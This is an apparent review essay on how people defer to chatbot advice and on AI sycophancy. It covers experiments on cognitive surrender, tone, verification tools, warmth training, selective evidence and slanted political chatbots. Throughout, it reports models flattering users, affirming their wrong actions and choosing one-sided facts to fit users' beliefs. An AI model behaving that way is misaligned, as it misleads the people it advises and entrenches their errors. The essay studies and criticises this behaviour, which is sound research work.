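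That trust wasn't obviously foolish, because the participants never saw the model's name and couldn't tell that it was a weak one. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, those models were often right, although all three failed on the car that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A person who had learned to trust chatbots like these would have been badly misled in the experiment. The questions were film trivia and the advice was wrong by design, so the results don't show how often people are misled this way in ordinary use, or whether they would have treated good advice differently.

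### Good and bad advice from one chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, made that comparison by varying the accuracy of the advice. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

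In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a difference of only 13 points.

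The 79.8% somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway, so some participants would have given them without help. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Even this weak selectivity was useful. Someone who copied every answer would need a chatbot that was right more than 45.8% of the time to beat the people working alone. Given how the participants behaved, a chatbot would improve their accuracy if it was right more than about 36% of the time. Most current chatbots would easily exceed that on puzzles like these, so for most users the help should outweigh the harm.

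People using the chatbot were 77.0% confident on average, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, and their confidence did not clearly fall if they happened to get more wrong advice. With about half the advice wrong, they got roughly 51% of the puzzles right, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone.

Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task, as when someone uses a calculator. Across their three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they classified 73% of cases as surrender. However, they inferred surrender from the final answers, so a participant who thought hard and found the bad explanation convincing would be counted as surrendering,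 just like one who didn't think at all.

They also propose that AI has become a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that it is now as influential as the other two. The experiments show a large influence, but ordinary advice-taking could explain it just as well, because no group received the same answers from a person. The face experiment, which used false labels, suggests people do give extra weight to a machine, at least on that task.

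In the third experiment, some participants were paid for right answers and told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted more of the right advice, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Feedback may have mattered more than money, since payment alone had little effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. But the difference in tasks could also explain the gap, because people can check a puzzle with arithmetic but can't work out the color of a turtle in a film they haven't seen.

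Chatbot users rarely get feedback like this. Even with feedback, the participants accepted more than half of the wrong advice, which is a concern wherever the law relies on a human reviewer to catch a machine's errors.

Time pressure makes it harder to decide whether to defer to a chatbot, because people in a rush benefit most from its help but have the least time to check it. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced the accuracy of people working without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, regular users of the chatbot got 71.3% right when its advice was good, but only 12.1% when its advice was bad.

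### A friendly tone and a show of reasoning

Most people can't look up how often a chatbot answers their question correctly, so they judge the answer by how it sounds. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested the effect of a conversational style on 477 people who thought they were trying a new health assistant. Each sent one prompt from a list and received false information. One claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

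Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and don't detect emotion. A conversational style seems to remove some of people's distrust of machines. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) similarly found that people agreed more with a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warmer.

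Developers can give a chatbot any tone they like, whatever its accuracy, so a friendly tone is a poor guide to whether its answers are right. The words "verified source" are an equally poor guide for language models judging whether a text is reliable.

Visible reasoning may also make an answer seem authoritative. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which often makes the answer more accurate. Products may show users these steps, a summary written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this display encourages deference in two stages. First, the steps look like a person working through a problem, so users come to see the program as something that can reason. Second, users who also believe that machines are more objective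 or more intelligent than people have a reason to prefer the program's judgement to their own.

The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment. It argues that a visible chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference, and that seeing a program as human-like isn't enough to produce deference either, since many humans would give bad advice on a drug dose.

The cited evidence comes mostly from other kinds of explanation. In one study, clinicians saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In a study of skin diagnosis, explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues likewise put unearned trust in longer explanations.

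Showing a model's reasoning steps should help a reader who can check them, as a physicist can check a derivation. Other readers can be misled, because the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and even a faithful account can lead to a wrong conclusion. Lack and colleagues want developers and teachers to discourage people from asking models to justify their answers. That seems too strong, because a justification can contain a checkable fact that a bare answer omits. A simple experiment could test whether people defer more when a chatbot shows its chain of thought.

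### Tools for checking

Liao and Sundar also tested whether their health assistant's users would become more skeptical if they could check its claims. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second could click a button to check the answer, a third had to click one before continuing, and a fourth had none of these.

McVerry reports that the icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of the participants checked the information when they had the option. Those who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so the tool may not explain all of their lower trust. The assistant gave only false information, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. A fair test would include true answers, which users should believe more after checking.

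People may click links to check AI answers less often outside an experiment. Lack and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Athena Chapekis and others in which fewer than 1% of searchers clicked a link to check one of Google's AI Overviews. Yazan and colleagues found that people kept relying on a chatbot's answers even when they had fact-checking tools. Whether they checked depended on the person. Some always did and others never did, so an optional fact-checking button will do the least for those who never check, who need it most.

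In the same study, people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. This doesn't prove that consulting a second chatbot improved their accuracy, because careful people may check more and also know more. A second chatbot may also make the same mistakes as the first.

### People who don't trust algorithms

Older research often found that people defer too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) described "algorithm aversion", in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. But Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. People also tend to give advice in general too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review which found that people move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, when moving halfway would make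 them more accurate.

These results may differ because of what people had already seen and done. Participants in the aversion studies had watched the algorithm fail, whereas those in the film experiments got a confident answer from a system whose track record they couldn't see. The order of events may matter too. In the face experiment, people gave their own answer first and then switched to the network's in only a third of disagreements. Shaw and Nave's participants could see the chatbot's answer before giving their own, and when it was wrong, they still followed it about 80% of the time. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but asking people to commit to an answer first is a simple precaution that should be properly tested.

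People who distrust AI can miss out on good advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. They trusted AI less than the regular users did, but scored about the same on a short intelligence test. Without a time limit, they got 51.5% of the puzzles right, while the regular users got 80.0% right with good advice and 20.4% with bad advice. The regular users' two scores average about 50%, so ignoring the chatbot didn't lower the skeptics' overall accuracy.

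The skeptics lost nothing by distrusting the chatbot because the researchers had made it wrong half the time. If it had been right 80% of the time and everyone had behaved the same way, the regular users would have scored about 68%, roughly 17 points more than the skeptics. This is only a rough estimate because people chose whether to use the chatbot. But it suggests that general advice to distrust AI would be a mistake for anyone whose chatbot is usually right.

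### Can a program be an authority?

Philosophers use the term epistemic authority for someone who is in a much better position than you to know about a subject and can help you learn about it, such as a doctor explaining your diagnosis. Philosophers disagree about whether a program can be one too. Some accounts require an authority to hold beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which most philosophers doubt that current AI can do. Others require only that the authority be more reliable than you. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) prefers the second kind and concludes that some AI systems qualify.

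In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) reject the idea that people have a duty to rely on a highly accurate AI, and argue that such systems can't be genuine experts. According to the summary of their article in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, an AI can have at most weak authority in certain contexts.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks that arguing over the definition of authority does little to settle when to rely on AI. Rico Hauswald, another philosopher, had proposed revising the concept so that AI could count as an authority. Bell would leave the concept alone and reason about an AI as if it were a human giving testimony, while keeping track of how it differs from one. This approach seems more useful to someone reading a chatbot's answer, since they have to decide what to do with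 it whether or not philosophers call the AI an authority.

A more practical dispute is how much of your own judgement to keep. Preemptionism is the view that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons altogether. Its supporters argue that if the authority has a record of being right more often than you, mixing in your own opinion will only make you less accurate. Lange defends the rival "total evidence" view, on which the AI's answer is one strong reason to weigh alongside your own.

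In the earlier example, the person who knew a fifth of the answers for certain scored 84% by keeping them, compared with 80% by copying the AI throughout. But if that person feels just as certain and is right on only 70% of those answers, keeping them gives 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 78%, which is worse than copying everything. Weighing your own evidence therefore helps only if you have a fairly good idea of when you are right. Overconfident people would do better to defer completely, but they are probably the least likely to do so.

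Lange's own objections to preemptionism concern cases where the authority is wrong. An AI may have missed something that the user knows, and a good record elsewhere can make it look infallible. Human experts often reveal their doubts by hesitating or contradicting themselves, while an AI may give no such sign. A doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an AI's unexplained verdict has nothing to fall back on if the verdict is wrong. The point about hesitation is weaker for chatbots, since developers can train them to say "I'm not sure".

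Lange would have people defer to a reliable AI by default, with four exceptions:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The film questions fell under the first exception, but the participants couldn't have known that. Shaw and Nave's feedback let people apply the second, and they became much better at rejecting bad advice. A patient can apply the fourth without help, for example when a chatbot recommends a medicine and the patient hasn't told it about an allergy. People can usually apply the first two only if somebody has tested the system on that kind of question and published the results. Lack and colleagues compare this to how doctors justify prescribing a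 drug. Doctors don't always know how a drug works, but clinical trials have shown which patients it helps.

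## Does an agreeable AI entrench what people already believe?

An agreeable AI can entrench people's beliefs, mainly by giving them facts that support their side and leaving out the rest. The clearest evidence comes from chatbots that researchers instructed to agree. Ordinary chatbots also tend to favour their users' views, but people's views did not clearly become more extreme when researchers compared these chatbots with no AI or with a chat about something else. In one experiment with 30 kinds of decision, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together.

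Sycophancy also affects when it makes sense to defer to a chatbot. A second opinion is useful because the adviser might disagree. If a chatbot would agree with whatever its user said, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right.

### How approval becomes agreement

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Shapira and others that tuning a model on human ratings makes it more sycophantic when answers that endorse the user's beliefs tend to earn higher rewards.

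Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a user says something false, and an untuned model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Raters who see both answers prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical description of tuning, the model's odds of agreeing become

(0.3 / 0.7) × 1.5^(1/β),

where β is a setting that holds the tuned model close to the original. At β = 1, the model agrees 39% of the time. At β = 0.2, which lets it move further, it agrees 76% of the time, even though raters preferred the correction in two cases out of five. The numbers are invented, but they show how training can turn a slight majority taste into the model's usual behavior, much as a low temperature makes a likely word almost certain.

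Users seem to prefer agreement to criticism. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants rated replies that affirmed their actions 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved, and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a version of a chatbot that was told to put accuracy above agreement. When a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer, this version was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary chatbot. But people who talked to it found it less respectful and less satisfying.

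But users don't seem to want more and more agreement. Naveed and Fain's participants gave similar ratings to the ordinary chatbot and to two versions told to be more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) even found a slight preference for the ordinary version. Approval probably rises as a chatbot goes from critical to mildly agreeable, then levels off. This would explain another result from Conlon and Schwardmann, who sent the same messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, but the imbalance has not clearly grown since 2024.

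Developers can still make a model too agreeable. According to One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, a small update to GPT-4o in 2025 made ChatGPT so flattering that social media filled with examples of it calling terrible ideas genius. OpenAI withdrew the update.

Estimates of how often chatbots are sycophantic depend on what researchers count. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a test on mathematics and medicine in which three leading models of the time behaved sycophantically in 58% of cases. That figure includes cases where the user was right and the model corrected its mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

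Sycophancy also varies by topic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Few claims on these subjects can be checked, so neither users nor raters can easily tell when the model is being sycophantic.

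### Training for warmth

A model can also become sycophantic without anyone rating its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies with more empathy and validating language, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write like the warmer replies.

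Training for warmth raised the models' error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had been wrong 4% to 35% of the time. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when it included a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

To check that warmth, not the extra training, was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which got worse at general knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

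The result doesn't prove that a kind tone must make a model less accurate. The warm replies contained validating language, so the models may have learned to validate claims as well as feelings, and more carefully chosen examples might teach them to validate only feelings. Still, the loss of accuracy is worrying because a friendly style also makes people more likely to believe false answers, as Liao and Sundar found with a health assistant.

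### Three heads in a row

Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even an ideal Bayesian, a person who updates every belief exactly as the rules of probability require.

Suppose a user knows that a coin is one of two kinds, both equally likely. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. The user guesses that it is the first kind and asks a chatbot for some results from a long record of flips. To please the user, the chatbot picks three flips that came up heads. Each head is four times as likely with the first coin as with the second, so the odds in its favor go from 1 to 1 to

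4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1.

The user's belief in the first coin has risen from 50% to 64/65, or about 98%. If the user had guessed the second coin, the chatbot would have picked three tails, and the user would now be equally sure of that coin.

The flips in this example were real, and the user's arithmetic was correct. The user's only mistake was to treat the flips as a random sample when the chatbot had chosen them to fit the guess. Someone who knew how the chatbot chose would learn nothing from the three heads and stay at 50%. The argument therefore doesn't assume wishful thinking or stubbornness, but it does assume that the user is wrong about how the evidence was chosen.

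Batista and Griffiths' own version is a little less extreme. Their chatbot produces examples at the rate that the user's guess predicts, so a user who guesses the first coin sees heads 80% of the time and one who guesses the second sees them 20% of the time. If half of a large group guesses each coin, half of the group sees a head on the first flip. A head raises belief in the first coin to 80% and a tail lowers it to 20%, so the group's average belief is

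0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

exactly where it began, whichever coin is real. If the coin is of the first kind and the chatbot reports honest flips, 80% of the group sees a head, and the average rises to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Honest evidence moves the group towards the truth. With the sycophantic chatbot, more flips make most users more confident in their own guesses but bring the group as a whole no closer to the truth.

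United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another model, in which the user is an ideal Bayesian who suggests a hunch to an AI. The AI affirms it, the user returns with a bolder version, and the AI affirms that too. The modelers call the result "delusional spiraling".

### Guessing the rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on people with a number game that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in 1960. Players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule behind them. Most people guess something too narrow, such as "add 2 each time", and then try sequences that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12.

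In this version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants played three rounds with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. Of the 557 participants, 504 gave a final guess.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
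|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule as people who used the default chatbot. They also lost a lot of confidence, which was mostly justified because about 70% of them still had the wrong rule. Users of the default chatbot grew slightly more confident, though 94% of them were wrong.

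The gap between random examples and the default chatbot is much too large to be chance, but several of the other comparisons are weak. The researchers predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming examples than with contradicting ones, but the difference was not significant. The difference between the default chatbot and the contradicting one, which did better, was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts differences only in the predicted direction.

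The default and confirming chatbots did not differ significantly in either column. Batista and Griffiths go further and call them equivalent, but for finding the rule they allowed a margin of 11.9 points either way, twice the default chatbot's success rate. The evidence that the two chatbots behave alike is therefore weaker than their claim suggests.

The experiment also had no group that worked without AI. Wason's players chose confirming examples on their own, so the default chatbot may have done no more harm than participants would have done without it. The experiment shows how much better the chatbot could have been, but random even numbers are an unusually high standard because only someone who already knows the rule can supply them.

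### Gun control and private quarrels

Political opinions are harder to shift than guesses about numbers. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on such opinions, with 3,285 participants in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, a second with a version told to validate the participant's view, and a third with a version told to challenge it. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

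Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. So the entrenchment came from a chatbot with special instructions, and the effect was small, though it took only a single brief conversation.

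Rathje and colleagues then asked which part of sycophancy was responsible. In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. The agreeing chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing one only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Flattery may therefore keep people coming back to a chatbot, while one-sided facts may change what they think.

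Naveed and Fain's participants discussed social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. Which version of the chatbot they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose some confidence than people who talked to the ordinary one. But only 200 people took part, split between four versions, so the study could easily have missed a shift as small as the one in the gun control experiment. It also had no comparison group that didn't use AI.

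Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels between people, where an adviser who simply takes your side can do obvious damage. They first gave 11 models thousands of messages from people seeking advice, and the models affirmed the users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them. This selection set the forum's own rate at 0% and meant the models could err only in the poster's favor, but siding with half of these posters is still a lot.

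Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effect on users. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that affirmed or criticized their actions.

| Experiment | Rise in conviction of being right | Fall in willingness to make amends |
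|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, human-like or machine-like style | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% | 10% |

These are large effects for one conversation, and they also appeared in participants' messages to the other person in the dispute. In those messages, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after affirmation.

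When people were told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less than one that supposedly came from a person, but it affected their judgement of the dispute just as much. The effect was stronger for participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

All of these figures compare an affirming AI with a critical one. Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI and no neutral chatbot, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference must therefore come from the critical AI, which may have persuaded people to apologize when they otherwise wouldn't have. In the live chats, nobody established who was right in the original quarrel, so participants who felt vindicated weren't necessarily wrong. But the affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so people may well get this kind of advice in ordinary use.

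### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with an ordinary chatbot to decisions made without AI, across a much wider range of problems. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that other researchers had assembled for an earlier study. Some had correct answers, such as working out a tax bill. Others were matters of preference or conscience, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the decisions involved real money.

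Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot had instructions either to behave like an ordinary commercial product or to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary version was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed with people and flattered them in all 30 tasks. The researchers measured its effect by checking whether it widened or narrowed the gap between the average choices of people who leaned up (towards giving more, for example) and people who leaned down. They expressed this gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices normally vary.

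| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change compared with no AI | – | −0.22 | −0.03 (no clear change) |

The ordinary chatbot moved the groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together, about a fifth of the original gap. Both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the only task with even weak evidence of divergence asked people what they would pay for two bags of coffee. On the tasks with correct answers, people also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, so on those tasks they weren't just converging on a shared mistake.

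Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive the two groups apart. Only 10% predicted convergence as large as the actual result. The survey mentioned sycophancy before asking for a prediction, which may have made the researchers more pessimistic.

The 0.22 estimate is probably somewhat too high. Three of the tasks were yes-or-no choices, where someone who leans towards "yes" can only move towards "no". Even random changes of mind therefore look like convergence. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's certainty about them, as they had done in the expert survey, the estimate fell to 0.13.

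Making the model more sycophantic, by raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%, still removed nearly all of the convergence. But none of the 102 other models the researchers tested was as sycophantic as this version, so a commercial chatbot would have to become much more agreeable before it pushed people apart on these decisions.

### Allowing for flattery

Advice that favors both sides can still bring them together. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this happens because users expect some flattery and discount it, as you might discount a friend's praise of your singing.

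Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest in shares. One leans towards $80 and the other towards $20. The AI's information points to $50, but it shifts its advice $15 towards whatever each person seems to want, so it recommends $65 to one and $35 to the other. If both expect a slant of $15 and correct for it, both invest $50.

| Slant in the advice | Slant the users expect | What the two people invest | Gap |
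|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | $80 and $20 | $60 |
| $15 | $15 | $50 and $50 | $0 |
| $30 | $15 | $65 and $35 | $30 |
| $15 | None | $65 and $35 | $30 |
| $45 | None | $95 and $5 | $90 |

Real people move only part of the way towards advice, but the pattern matches several results. An AI produces less convergence when it is more sycophantic than its users are used to. The same is true of an ordinary AI whose users don't expect slant, and participants who used AI less than once a week did converge less. The people at risk are those in the last row, who, like the user with the coin, take very slanted advice at face value.

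Participants also weighted supporting and opposing arguments about equally. Because the chatbot raised more supporting ones, people who added them up would have moved further in the direction they were leaning.

However, other experiments suggest that users don't notice the slant. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". People can hardly correct deliberately for a slant they don't notice, though they may habitually discount any chatbot's encouragement.

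Convergence can happen without discounting. In the fourth row of the table, users take the advice at face value and the gap still halves, because slanted advice can be more moderate than their starting views. In the experiment, choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and, on tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. These analyses are exploratory and correlational, so the discounting account is plausible but unproven.

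### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the comparisons that the researchers chose.

| Experiment | Kind of AI | Compared with | Did people become more entrenched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary | Random examples | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming | Critical AI | Yes |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to agree | Chat about pets | Yes, slightly |
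| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary | Chat about pets | No clear change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to be more agreeable | No AI | No clear change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No AI | No, they converged |

The two comparisons between getting an ordinary chatbot's advice and going without it found no clear entrenchment, but the experiments that compared such a chatbot, or something like it, with a better adviser did. These findings are compatible, since a chatbot may leave people better off than they would be alone and still be much worse than one that told them what they had missed.

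The choice of facts also mattered more than the tone in these experiments. Flattery without facts didn't make political attitudes more extreme. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. When Batista and Griffiths instructed a chatbot to praise participants, 11.8% of its users found the rule, no fewer than with the default chatbot. Correcting a chatbot's one-sided evidence is therefore more important than removing its compliments.

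The kind of judgement probably also matters. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had never thought about the decisions before and had no reason to defend their first leaning. People who quarrel with a sister or argue about guns have much more invested in being right. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is involved. Choices and beliefs can also change separately. In their experiment, participants' choices converged, but their confidence that the right answer lay on their own side did not clearly change.

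These conversations were all too short to rule out the slow spiral in the Bayesian model. Penn State describes research in which models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views accurately from the conversation. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation has far more evidence of a user's views than one that has talked with them for three minutes.

### Asking instead of telling

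A chatbot can't choose evidence to fit a guess the user hasn't revealed, so a simple remedy may be to ask a question without revealing the guess. Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into several statements of the same idea. Two AI graders then scored the models' answers for agreement, flattery and similar signs of sycophancy.

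Models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked questions, but scored 24 percentage points higher when users made statements. They also became more sycophantic as users sounded more certain. "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", which produced more than a plain statement.

The researchers then compared ways of handling a statement. The scores below come from their statistical model, and lower means less sycophantic.

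| What happened to the user's statement | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model answered it as written | 1.13 |
| The model had instructions not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A separate model turned it into a question and passed that on | −0.55 |

Rewriting the user's message worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, except when the rewrite only changed "I believe" to "the user believes", which helped less than the instruction. Rewriting worked best when another model did it and the answering model saw only the resulting question, perhaps because it then had less evidence of what the user thought.

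Users can make a chatbot less likely to simply agree with them by asking neutral questions. Batista and Griffiths point out that a chatbot will probably agree with someone who asks whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", and equally with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. "How has the average length of films changed since 2000?" reveals less about what the user believes. Wording matters in web searches too, where people tend to type "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would return more balanced results.

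A developer could build the rewriting step into a product so that it also helps people who never think about their wording. The rewrite would have to keep any details that a good answer depends on, such as a user's symptoms or the history of a quarrel. Dubois and colleagues chose questions without clear answers, so their scores don't show whether the rewritten versions made the models more accurate. They also measured only the models' answers, so it would take an experiment with readers to show whether the rewriting changes what people believe.

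## What do AI answers do to public opinion as a whole?

AI can change public opinion by pushing many people in the same direction or by leading them to make the same mistakes. In experiments, a slanted chatbot, summary or writing assistant usually moves its users somewhat in one short session. Hidden political arguments had much less effect over eight weeks of everyday use, partly because the subject seldom came up. Shared mistakes are harder to measure but may matter more, because people can become collectively worse at judging a question even as each of them becomes better informed.

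### Slanted chatbots, summaries and suggestions

A chatbot with a political slant can move people away from their own party's priorities. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to imagine they were mayors and divide a city's remaining money among four services. Participants then discussed their plans with GPT-3.5-turbo and divided the money again. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal for some people, conservative for others and neutral for the rest. Participants changed their budgets most when the chatbot's slant opposed their party.

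| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 (no clear change) |

These changes are large for a conversation in which people sent an average of five messages. But almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so many of them invited the influence. Of those with a slanted chatbot, 54% noticed the slant. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing it protected them, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The slanted versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one. They differed in what they emphasized, such as the sacrifices of veterans or help for the most vulnerable residents, which would give a fact-checker little to correct.

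In a second task, participants asked the chatbot about little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. On the two subjects that liberals usually favor, the "neutral" chatbot moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. An experiment that uses a standard chatbot as its baseline can therefore miss that chatbot's own slant.

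In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) measured that kind of unrequested slant. They had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The accounts came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

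| Account | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 |

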